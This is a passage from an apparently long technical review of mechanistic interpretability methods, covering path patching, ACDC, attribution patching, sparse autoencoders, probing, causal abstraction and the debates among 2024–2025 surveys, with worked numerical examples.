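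A later critique, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), questioned the traces themselves. Many factual traces did not show the separate roles that Meng and colleagues had described for feed-forward layers and attention, even after averaging over examples. It also tested whether ROME's edits carried over to synonyms and to reversed statements of the same fact. Scores were much lower than on the edited sentence, which suggests that ROME had changed an association between particular words more than a piece of knowledge.

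### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Causal tracing shows which locations in a model matter, but a circuit also includes the connections between them. Ordinary patching can't identify these connections, because changing one component affects everything downstream. If patching head A changes the output, A may act only through a later head B, or it may act on the output directly while B amplifies the signal. Path patching separates these cases by replacing A's contribution only on the route to one chosen target, while every other component still receives A's original value. If patching the direct route from A to the output changes the answer, A has a direct effect.

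*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object of a sentence. One example mentions Mary and John, then has John giving a drink, and stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated examples, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average.

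Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, taking corrupted activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first patched the direct route from each head to the logits and found three heads in the last few layers that strongly pushed the answer towards "Mary". These name mover heads attend to one of the earlier names and copy it. Wang and colleagues then found four heads that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". In a further round, they found heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. Together, these heads find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

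The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Some of the classes were unexpected. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being too confident. Wang and colleagues found another unexpected class when they disabled all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and they identified eight backup heads that had taken over.

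The paper was also unusual in how it tested its explanation, with three criteria:

- *Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs about as well as the whole model. To measure this, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model stay similar when a researcher disables the same heads in both. This catches backups that the circuit has left out.
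- *Minimality* means that every head in the circuit contributes something. Each one did, though in some cases the contribution was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit did not pass every completeness test. It differed only slightly from the model when Wang and colleagues disabled random sets of heads, or a whole class at a time, but a search for the worst possible set found discrepancies of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Faithfulness alone would also have been a poor guide, because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the full circuit, but did worse when they disabled random sets of heads.

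They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

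The explanation covers only sentences from 15 templates in one small model, and it deals only with attention heads. The model could not do the task at all when Wang and colleagues disabled every feed-forward layer after the first, but they left the role of these layers for later work.

### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several circuit papers had followed the same workflow. Researchers chose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decided how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons. Finally, they patched repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour did not depend on. The paper's main algorithm, ACDC, automates this last step.

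ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. It compares the predictions of the pruned graph with those of the full model using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.
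2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges leading into it. Replace what passes along this edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much the KL divergence rises. If it rises by less than the threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the other edges into the node, then move to earlier nodes until none are left.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the current graph has a divergence of 0.020. Corrupting one edge raises the divergence to 0.023, an increase of 0.003, so ACDC deletes the edge. Corrupting the next edge raises it to 0.060, an increase of 0.037, so ACDC keeps that edge. Because ACDC judges each edge against the current graph, many small increases can add up, and the order in which it visits the edges can matter. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case.

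"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number larger than 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

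ACDC's performance on other tasks was uneven. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros instead. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. Conmy and colleagues also note that the reference circuits were unreliable, since the people who found them had probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. A person still has to choose the task and prompts, and work out what the remaining components do.

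ACDC is also slow, because it tests edges one at a time. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in a 2023 blog post, covers every patch with one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For an activation *a* and a measure *m*, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

estimated effect = (*a* in the clean run − *a* in the corrupted run) × (gradient of *m* with respect to *a* in the corrupted run)

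When *a* is a vector, the researcher multiplies the gradient and the change in activation entry by entry and adds up the results. This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the measure changes at the same rate however far the activation moves. If the gradient is 0.5 and the patch would raise the activation by 2, the estimated increase in the measure is 1.

The assumption fails when something downstream has a threshold. Suppose a later neuron outputs *a* − 1 if *a* is greater than 1 and zero otherwise, and its output adds directly to the logit difference. Let *a* be 0.5 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching in the clean value raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But at 0.5 the neuron is off, and a tiny change in *a* doesn't affect its output, so the gradient is zero. The estimate is the change in *a* times the gradient, or 2.5 × 0 = 0, so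 the method misses the component.

Starting from the clean run gives a better estimate in this case. The gradient there is 1 and the activation falls by 2.5, so the estimated effect is -2.5, compared with a true effect of -2. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attribution patching, and a refinement called AtP*, as ways to speed up the search in large models. It is sensible to use the estimates to shortlist components and then run full activation patching on those, though this will miss any component whose effect was wrongly estimated as zero.

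### Dictionary learning

The methods so far require choosing units to patch, usually whole layers, heads or neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these are often the wrong units. Dictionary learning tries to undo the kind of superposition seen in the toy models of 2022 by recovering the feature directions from the activations alone. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

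A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a list of feature strengths **f**, which is usually much longer than **x**. The decoder then tries to rebuild **x** from **f**. In the basic version,

**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *W*ₑ and *W*_d are weight matrices, and **b**ₑ and **b**_d are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive value. Each column of *W*_d is the direction of one feature, usually fixed at length 1. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation **x̂**. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which tends to leave only a few active at a time. λ sets the balance between the two parts.

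Take an activation with two dimensions, **x** = (2.2, 1.6), and a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the encoder measures how far **x** points along each direction, which gives 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. All three look active, because the directions overlap. The encoder then adds its offsets, say -1.2, -2 and -0.6, to get 1, -0.4 and 2. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the feature strengths are 1, 0 and 2. With **b**_d set to zero, the decoder adds up the directions:

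1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

This rebuilds the activation exactly, but so would strengths of 2.2, 1.6 and 0. With more features than dimensions, there are always many solutions, and the penalty determines which one training favours. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 for the first solution and 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38 for the second, so training favours the first. Whether the network itself uses this solution depends on whether its features are sparse.

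The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths slightly, which researchers call shrinkage. If the third strength drops from 2 to 1.95, the error in the rebuilt activation adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the loss, but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the total loss is lower. Some later designs try to correct this.

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, applied them to small models. In October, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by a team at the AI company Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. Its main example broke these neurons down into over 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. In May 2024, about twenty months after the work on artificial features in toy networks,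 Anthropic reported training autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

The evidence that autoencoders had found real features changed as researchers moved from toy models to language models. Researchers build the true features into a toy model, so they can check whether an autoencoder has found them. A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers could instead measure how well the autoencoder rebuilt activations and how few features it used, and judge whether the inputs that activated a feature had something in common. Räuker and colleagues had warned about this last kind of evidence.

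Patching offered a stronger test, because a researcher can change a feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. By early 2024, researchers were already combining patching with dictionary learning. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as one that used patching, and they list sparse autoencoder features, along with heads, neurons and layers, as things a researcher can patch.

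## Observation against intervention: two surveys of 2024

By 2024, researchers could look for features by reading a model's activations or test them by changing those activations. Räuker and colleagues had recognized this difference but sorted methods by part of the network. Two surveys of 2024 made it central. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, which Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves posted in April, uses it as the first axis of its taxonomy. In August, Mueller and colleagues posted *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, which describes the whole field in terms of interventions. They published a revised version in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, with a title that narrows it to natural language processing.

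### Four axes

Bereska and Gavves ask four questions about each method. Does it only analyse what the model computes, or does it change something inside? Do researchers apply it before, during or after training? Does it cover a small part of the model, such as one neuron, or all of it? Does it give a partial account or a comprehensive one?

Ten of the eleven kinds of method in their table are post hoc. The exception is intrinsic methods, such as training procedures that encourage a network to form modules, so the second question separates only one kind from the rest. The first question splits the ten post hoc kinds into six observational and four interventional ones.

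Among the observational methods, feature visualisation (synthesising an input that excites a neuron) and exemplar methods (finding real inputs that do) are local and partial. The logit lens is global but partial. Probes, including the more elaborate "structured" ones, can be local or global and partial or comprehensive, depending on what the researcher looks for. Among the interventional methods, activation patching is local and partial, while path patching can be global because it follows information across layers. Causal abstraction and hypothesis testing, which check a complete proposed explanation against the model, are global and comprehensive.

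Sparse autoencoders are classed as observational but comprehensive, which is an odd position in this scheme. Bereska and Gavves reason that an autoencoder works on particular activations but is meant to disentangle features across the entire model. The "comprehensive" label fits that aim better than the method's results, because researchers usually train each autoencoder on activations from a single place in the model, and even a full list of the features there would leave out what the model does with them. Elsewhere in the survey, comprehensive interpretability means an exhaustive understanding of a model's behaviour, which such a list can't provide on its own.

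The survey also uses "local" in two senses. In the taxonomy, the word describes how much of the model a method covers, but later it describes explanations of particular decisions, as it did in explainable AI.

Bereska and Gavves also separate mechanistic interpretability from three other approaches:

- Behavioural work studies only inputs and outputs, so researchers can apply it to proprietary models.
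- Attributional work traces an output back to parts of the input, typically with gradients.
- Concept-based work is top-down. The researcher starts with a high-level concept such as honesty, looks for it in the model's representations, and sometimes strengthens or weakens it there.

Mechanistic work, by comparison, is bottom-up. It starts from features, neurons, layers and connections, and aims to explain causally how they turn inputs into outputs.

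Concept-based and mechanistic work are hard to separate. Bereska and Gavves list probing, which trains classifiers on activations, as their first concept-based technique, but they also include it in their table of mechanistic methods. They say the difference lies in the goals, because explainable AI had mostly probed for high-level concepts while mechanistic researchers want to uncover the underlying computation. They concede that this is a nuance and not a clear-cut distinction. Whether a method intervenes doesn't separate the two either, since most of the post hoc methods in the mechanistic table are observational and concept-based researchers often intervene.

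### What a probe can show

The distinction between observation and intervention had been most useful in practice for probing. A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful one can learn the task from the training labels instead of finding the answer in the activations.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether activations encode parts of speech. For the control task, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A large probe that scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random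 ones has a selectivity of 5 points, while a small probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points. The small probe's accuracy is slightly lower, but it is much better evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

Bereska and Gavves suggest another way to avoid the problem. If a model represents features as directions, a linear probe should find any feature the model represents explicitly, so a failed probe suggests that the feature isn't there. This puts more trust in a failed probe than Räuker and colleagues did, and one of the survey's own examples shows the risk. Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on games of Othello. When they labelled the pieces black or white, only a non-linear probe could decode the board. Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe was enough if the labels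 were "mine" and "the opponent's", so the earlier linear probes had failed because the labels were wrong.

Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite truth values. According to Bereska and Gavves, Farquhar and colleagues found that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition equally well, and that the results depend heavily on the prompt.

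Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction. For an activation of (2.2, 1.6) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), this part is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (0.64, -0.48).
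3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property.
4. Let the model finish its computation from the altered activations, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

Removing directions does some damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. They found no correlation between how well a probe could recover a property and how much the model's predictions depended on it. This is a strong reason against ranking properties by probing accuracy, as much of the earlier literature had done.

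Erasure leaves intact anything the model encodes non-linearly, and Mueller and colleagues note that erasure studies tend to focus on single layers. A later method, LEACE, provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the erased concept, and researchers can apply it at every layer.

Researchers had settled for correlations for a practical reason. Mueller and colleagues recount that networks in the 1980s were small enough for people to label every neuron and weight. The large shared models of the 2010s were too big for this, so researchers turned to visualisation, saliency maps and probes because these were fast.

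### The indirect effect

Mueller and colleagues base their survey on a definition of causation by the philosopher David Lewis. An event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a neural network, a researcher can check the second condition by running the model again with one internal value changed. The size of the resulting change is the mediator's indirect effect:

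IE = *m*(*V* = *v* | *X* = *x*) − *m*(do(*V* = *v′*) | *X* = *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *V* is the mediator and *m* is a numerical measure of the model's behaviour. In the first term, the model runs normally and the mediator takes its natural value *v*. In the second, the input stays the same but the researcher sets the mediator to another value, *v′*. The "do" means that the value is set rather than observed.

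One of the survey's examples is subject-verb agreement. The input is "The key", and *m* is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Suppose *m* is 0.6 for this input and −0.5 for "The keys". The researcher runs "The key" again, replacing the output of one attention head with its value from "The keys", and *m* drops to 0.1. The head's indirect effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The total effect of changing the noun is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, so changing this head's output alone produces a little under half of the total effect. If *m* had instead risen to 0.7, the indirect effect would be −0.1, meaning that the head's normal output slightly favors the wrong verb. The sign depends on the order of subtraction, and a figure caption in the survey uses the opposite order from the formula.

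This is what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, so backup heads can hide a mediator's importance here too.

### Choosing a mediator

Mueller and colleagues argue that earlier surveys had sorted studies by method and so missed that different methods often share the same unit of analysis, with the same strengths and weaknesses. They therefore sort first by the type of mediator:

| Mediator | Main advantage | Main drawback | Usual search |
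|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer, or its attention or feed-forward part | There are few to test | Each carries too much information to interpret | Exhaustive, or supervised probing |
| Neuron | Small and easy to list | Often polysemantic | Exhaustive |
| Set of neurons | Can capture a concept spread over several neurons | The number of possible sets explodes | Greedy search or learned masks |
| Attention head | Few to test, and shows how information moves between tokens | Almost always polysemantic, and other heads may compensate | Exhaustive |
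| Subspace of several dimensions | Can capture a variable spread across many neurons | Needs a prior hypothesis and carefully matched data | Supervised optimisation |
| Single direction | Often matches one recognisable concept | Infinitely many candidates, and the one found may not be faithful to the model | Probes or sparse autoencoders |
| Non-linear unit | Can capture features that directions miss | Few methods exist for finding it | Little explored |

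In the limiting case, a researcher replaces a whole layer's output with its value from "The keys". All the model's information has to pass through the layer, so this gives exactly the same result as changing the input. The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect, 1.1 in the example, at every layer, so it doesn't show where the model handles grammatical number.

Researchers can learn more from smaller units, but there are many more of them to test. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 144 attention heads. Each layer's output has 768 entries, so there are 9,216 candidates if researchers test entries one at a time. A single layer has 2⁷⁶⁸ − 1 possible non-empty sets of entries, a number with 232 digits, and infinitely many directions.

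Mueller and colleagues call every such entry a neuron. Bereska and Gavves use the word only where the architecture treats individual entries differently from other directions, for example because an activation function acts on each entry separately. Where the architecture makes no such distinction, they see no reason to expect features to line up with the entries. Under this stricter definition, some rows of the table cover both neurons and entries that don't count as neurons.

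How researchers search depends on how many candidates there are. An exhaustive search changes each candidate separately and measures its indirect effect. It needs no theory of how the model does the task, but takes at least one run per candidate. Supervised searches need labels or a hypothesis. They include probes, masks trained to pick out the relevant components, and methods that directly optimise the result of an intervention. Unsupervised searches, chiefly sparse autoencoders and clustering, return a finite list of candidates without either. Classifying methods by how they search is separate from classifying them as correlational or causal, because a supervised search can be correlational, as probing is, or causal.

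Mueller and colleagues classify sparse autoencoders as correlational. Standard training doesn't test whether changing a feature would change the model's output, so a feature may describe a pattern in the activations that later layers don't use. Some newer versions, such as one by Braun and colleagues, are trained to preserve the model's output, so this objection applies less to them.

Mueller and colleagues also deny that gradient-based estimates are strictly causal. In their terms, attribution patching doesn't establish counterfactual dependence, because the researcher never runs the model with the changed value. For the same reason, it can miss the effect of a neuron that is off in the corrupted run.

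Mueller and colleagues consider a mediator good if it uses little of the network (sparsity), explains a wide range of data (generality), explains only the behaviour in question (selectivity) and stays true to the original model (faithfulness). These criteria trade off against one another, so the best compromise depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues suggest directions found by unsupervised methods for explaining a behaviour without a prior theory, and subspaces for testing an existing theory. Heads, neurons or whole layers may be enough for finding roughly where a model does something, though they cite Hase and colleagues' finding that the place located this way is not necessarily the best place to edit.

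Researchers also use "faithfulness" in different ways. Mueller and colleagues point out that some use it to mean that a circuit reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes, while others count only the components that help performance. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, which lower the score of the right answer, belong in the circuit under the first meaning but not the second.

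### Causal abstraction and alignment search

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed, tests a complete hypothesis about how a network does a task, whereas a list of components with large indirect effects does not explain how the network does it. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small causal model, says which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether the model and the network respond to interventions in the same way.

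One hypothesis about a network that adds three numbers is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. It should then compute S = 3 and answer 6 when given 1, 2 and 3, and compute S = 9 and answer 15 when given 4, 5 and 6. To test this, a researcher runs the network on the first input but replaces the activation that supposedly holds S with the corresponding activation from the second. The hypothesis predicts that the answer will be 9 + 3 = 12, and the test supports it if the network answers 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the network's answer matches the prediction is the interchange intervention accuracy. The test is more demanding than checking whether a patch has a large effect, because the hypothesis has to predict the new answer.

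Bereska and Gavves place full causal abstraction at the strict end of a range of these tests. Causal scrubbing, by Chan and colleagues, is at the permissive end. It replaces activations with others that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's performance holds. In the example, an activation from 0 and 3 should work as well as one from 1 and 2, since both pairs add up to 3. Locally consistent abstractions fall in between, since they compare the network with the explanation only one step beyond the intervention. Stricter tests rule out more bad explanations but make an acceptable one harder to find.

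The activation that holds S may be spread over many neurons and mixed with other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a rotation of the activation space, which gives it a new set of axes. The researcher swaps the values along one or a few of these axes between two runs, and training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. Unlike a probe, DAS searches for directions by their effect on the output.

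As Mueller and colleagues explain, the main drawback is that someone has to guess the mechanism first. If the guess is wrong, a low score doesn't show which part needs to change. The same causal graph can also fit several verbal explanations, depending on the data. And because the rotation is trained, the procedure can overfit or find something the original model never used.

### Can subspace patching mislead?

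The last of these worries led to a public dispute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that patching a subspace can change a model's answer exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't store the relevant information there.

They illustrate the problem with a very small network that computes three hidden values from one input number. The first and third values are copies of the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second value plus the third, so only the third contributes to it. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 2 × 0 + 1 = 1. An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

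Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between the first two values. This changes their average from 0.5 to 2.5, its value in the second run, and leaves the difference between them at 1. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input perfectly, though neither of the values it changed plays a part in the network's normal behaviour. It used variation in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to change the second, which does affect the output but is normally constant.

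A search that optimises the effect of a patch could easily find such a direction. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They connected the problem to ROME's method of changing one weight matrix, and suggested that it could explain why Hase and colleagues had found that edits work in layers where tracing finds little. They also described a successful case of subspace patching in the indirect-object task, where earlier circuit analysis had already shown where to expect the feature.

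Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included developers of DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered intuitive and desirable explanations, including ones that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

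A successful patch isn't enough to locate a feature, and the main question is what further evidence to require. In the small network, patching the first two values separately would expose the problem, because neither has any effect alone. But if a feature is spread across several units, splitting its direction into parts may make a good explanation look bad, as Wu and colleagues argue. Their reply is a good reason not to use such a decomposition as an automatic test. Evidence from elsewhere in the circuit, of the kind that supported the successful case, still seems hard to do without.

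### Cases on the boundary

Several common experiments are difficult to classify as observational or interventional. One is to train a sparse autoencoder, pick a feature and switch it off. Bereska and Gavves recommend this combination, using the autoencoder to find candidate features and patching to test them. Mueller and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues found switching off sparse features significantly more effective than switching off neurons. The autoencoder's dictionary of features is still correlational and the ablation is causal, so the label should apply to the experiment rather than the tool. A successful ablation shows that the feature's direction affects the output, but the feature's verbal description still has to be checked separately, because such descriptions can both miss relevant inputs and include irrelevant ones.

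The two surveys classify attribution patching differently. Bereska and Gavves discuss it under intervention, as a faster way to estimate components' importance, while Mueller and colleagues call it technically non-causal. Calling it non-causal describes more accurately what the researcher does, but grouping it with interventions better fits the question the researcher is trying to answer, since the estimates are predictions about interventions.

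A researcher who steers with a probe direction moves from observation to intervention. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar in 2018, when they used gradients from a probe to modify a network's activations. If adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, the direction can influence that behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, because adding a large enough multiple of it may move activations outside their usual range. Bereska and Gavves say that such interventions don't work through specific mechanisms, though they consider them a promising route to high-level causal understanding.

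In Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the researcher copies an activation into a run in which the model generates text about it, then reads that text as a description of what the activation contains. Any classification based on procedure would count this as an intervention, although its purpose is to observe.

How LIME is classified can depend on which of its steps one looks at, since it alters the input many times and then fits a simple model to the results. In their definitions, Mueller and colleagues give it as an example of a method that is causal but not mechanistic, because it intervenes on inputs but not internals. In their history of the field, they list it among correlational methods.

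The distinction between observation and intervention is therefore more useful for judging evidence than for classifying techniques. Whichever method suggested a claim about a model, it is useful to ask whether anyone changed the internal value and watched the output.

### At the margins

Bereska and Gavves give most of their method section to probes, lenses, autoencoders, patching and causal abstraction. They cover behavioural and attributional methods in a paragraph each, as background. They give a short section to developmental interpretability, which studies how internal structures form during training, and describe it as "primarily a distinct field". This is a little surprising, because one of that field's main examples links the formation of induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns) to a sudden improvement in learning from context. They present representation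 engineering, the top-down search for directions that control concepts such as honesty, mainly as a possible complement to mechanistic work.

Mueller and colleagues treat saliency maps, SHAP and influence functions as historical background. They give little space to non-linear mediators because few studies had looked for them, but they cite evidence that some features require such mediators. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, which no single direction can capture.

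More consequentially, Mueller and colleagues moved the replacement value *v′* to an appendix, though they acknowledge that it significantly affects which components look important. A matched prompt such as "The keys" isolates one contrast, while zero or an average value removes information more broadly. Zero is especially doubtful because a neuron's normal resting value may not be zero. Two studies that both count as interventional can therefore use the same mediator and the same search but identify different parts of the model.

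Such differences matter more because, as Mueller and colleagues found, researchers in most studies devised their own evaluations and compared their methods only with others that used the same mediators. Mueller's team called for a shared set of models, tasks and metrics, and a benchmark of that kind followed in 2025.

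## The 2025 open-problems paper and the meaning of "mechanistic"

The 2024 surveys helped readers find out whether a method was causal or which units it studied, but they were less helpful for planning an investigation from start to finish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) arranged much the same methods as steps in a procedure. The paper has about 30 authors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, including Nanda and Geiger, who had taken opposite sides over subspace patching. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and the paper includes a note that it doesn't necessarily reflect any individual author's views.

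Sharkey and colleagues describe three threads of interpretability research, which roughly follow its history. One is building models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Another is explaining why a model made a particular decision, which led to input attribution methods such as LIME once networks became too large to read. The most recent is explaining how a model solves a general class of problems. They reserve "mechanistic" for this last thread, which they define as research on the mechanisms behind a network's ability to generalise. Because the definition depends on the question being studied rather than the method, it covers probing and dictionary learning as well as circuits.

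Sharkey and colleagues include interpretable design among the open problems in mechanistic interpretability, since training a network that is easy to decompose might take less effort than training an ordinary one and then decomposing it.

### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic work into two approaches, reverse engineering and concept-based work. In reverse engineering, a researcher splits the network into parts and then works out what each part does. In concept-based work, the researcher starts from a human concept. Bereska and Gavves had kept this second approach separate from mechanistic interpretability.

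The case for reverse engineering is that networks may use concepts nobody would think to look for. Some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which a researcher who probed only for fins and scales would miss. A small transformer trained on modular addition (like adding hours on a clock) used a method based on Fourier transforms that researchers understood only in retrospect.

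Reverse engineering has three steps, and the standard techniques belong to different ones:

| Step | Question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose | What are the parts? | Using neurons, heads or layers; principal component analysis; dictionary learning |
| Describe the causes | What activates this part? | Inputs that activate it most; attribution; feature synthesis |
| Describe the effects | What does this part change? | Logit lens; activation and path patching; steering |
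| Validate | Does the description predict anything new? | Predicting activations or the effect of an ablation; explaining failures; rebuilding the part by hand; practical tasks |

Suppose an autoencoder produces a feature whose strongest examples are all about French landmarks. The autoencoder has done the decomposition, and "French landmarks" is a candidate description. To validate it, a researcher could test whether the feature responds to a new sentence about Mont-Saint-Michel, and whether switching it off makes "Paris" less likely after the Eiffel Tower prompt. If either test fails, the description may be wrong, or the feature may not be a sensible part to describe, and the researcher has to go back to an earlier step.

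Patching can be used for both description and validation, because researchers often check a description with a different method from the one that suggested it. Probing belongs to concept-based work. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using it only to generate hypotheses, which researchers need to test with interventions or other kinds of probe. They also repeat a complaint from the 2022 survey that researchers often treat hypotheses as conclusions. The strictest validation they describe is a fair comparison with rival methods on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked.

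Circuit discovery mixes the two approaches. Researchers first choose a task, then look for the components responsible for it. Their choice depends on how people divide up what a model does, which may not match the divisions in the model's own computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits' performance varied widely between prompts for the same task, so a circuit could match the model well on average but poorly on a given prompt. They also warn of "streetlight interpretability", because researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were easy to define and study.

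### The objections to dictionary learning

Sharkey and colleagues call dictionary learning the most popular family of unsupervised decomposition methods, then raise eight objections to it. The most basic is that dictionaries rebuild activations too inaccurately. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Much of the error is predictable from the original activation, which suggests that the dictionaries are missing structure. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the extreme case every data point would have its own feature, which would explain nothing. Another objection is that the method takes a lot of computing power, because the dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself.

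Three objections concern what the method assumes or ignores:

- *Linearity.* Dictionary learning assumes that networks represent concepts as directions. The success of linear probes and steering suggests that this is true of some concepts, but researchers have found models in which it isn't true of all.
- *Sparsity.* A decomposition with fewer active features isn't always easier to understand. Features can split into ever more specific versions, and a specific feature can take over cases that a general one should cover, leaving something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".
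- *Geometry.* A list of separate directions leaves out how features are arranged, such as the circle formed by the days of the week.

The method is also hard to apply to representations spread over several attention heads or layers, and it may not find the concept a researcher needs. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had them. If the features found depend on the autoencoder's training text, that is a problem for a method meant to find a network's basic units.

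The remaining objection is that dictionary learning decomposes activations, whereas a network's mechanisms are in its weights and nonlinearities. Better training could reduce the errors and perhaps the compute required, but even a perfect list of the features before and after a layer wouldn't explain how the layer turns one set into the other.

### From features to circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had already taken a step towards explaining this by using autoencoder features as circuit nodes. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. They treated each activation as the sum of its features and an error term, and included the errors as nodes so that the circuit would still describe the original model.

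Marks and colleagues had too many features to patch separately, so they estimated indirect effects from gradients. Attribution patching uses the gradient at one point, but they averaged it over ten points between the two activation values. In the earlier example of a neuron with a threshold, the true effect was -2 and the one-point estimates were -2.5 and zero. The ten-point average gives -1.75, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

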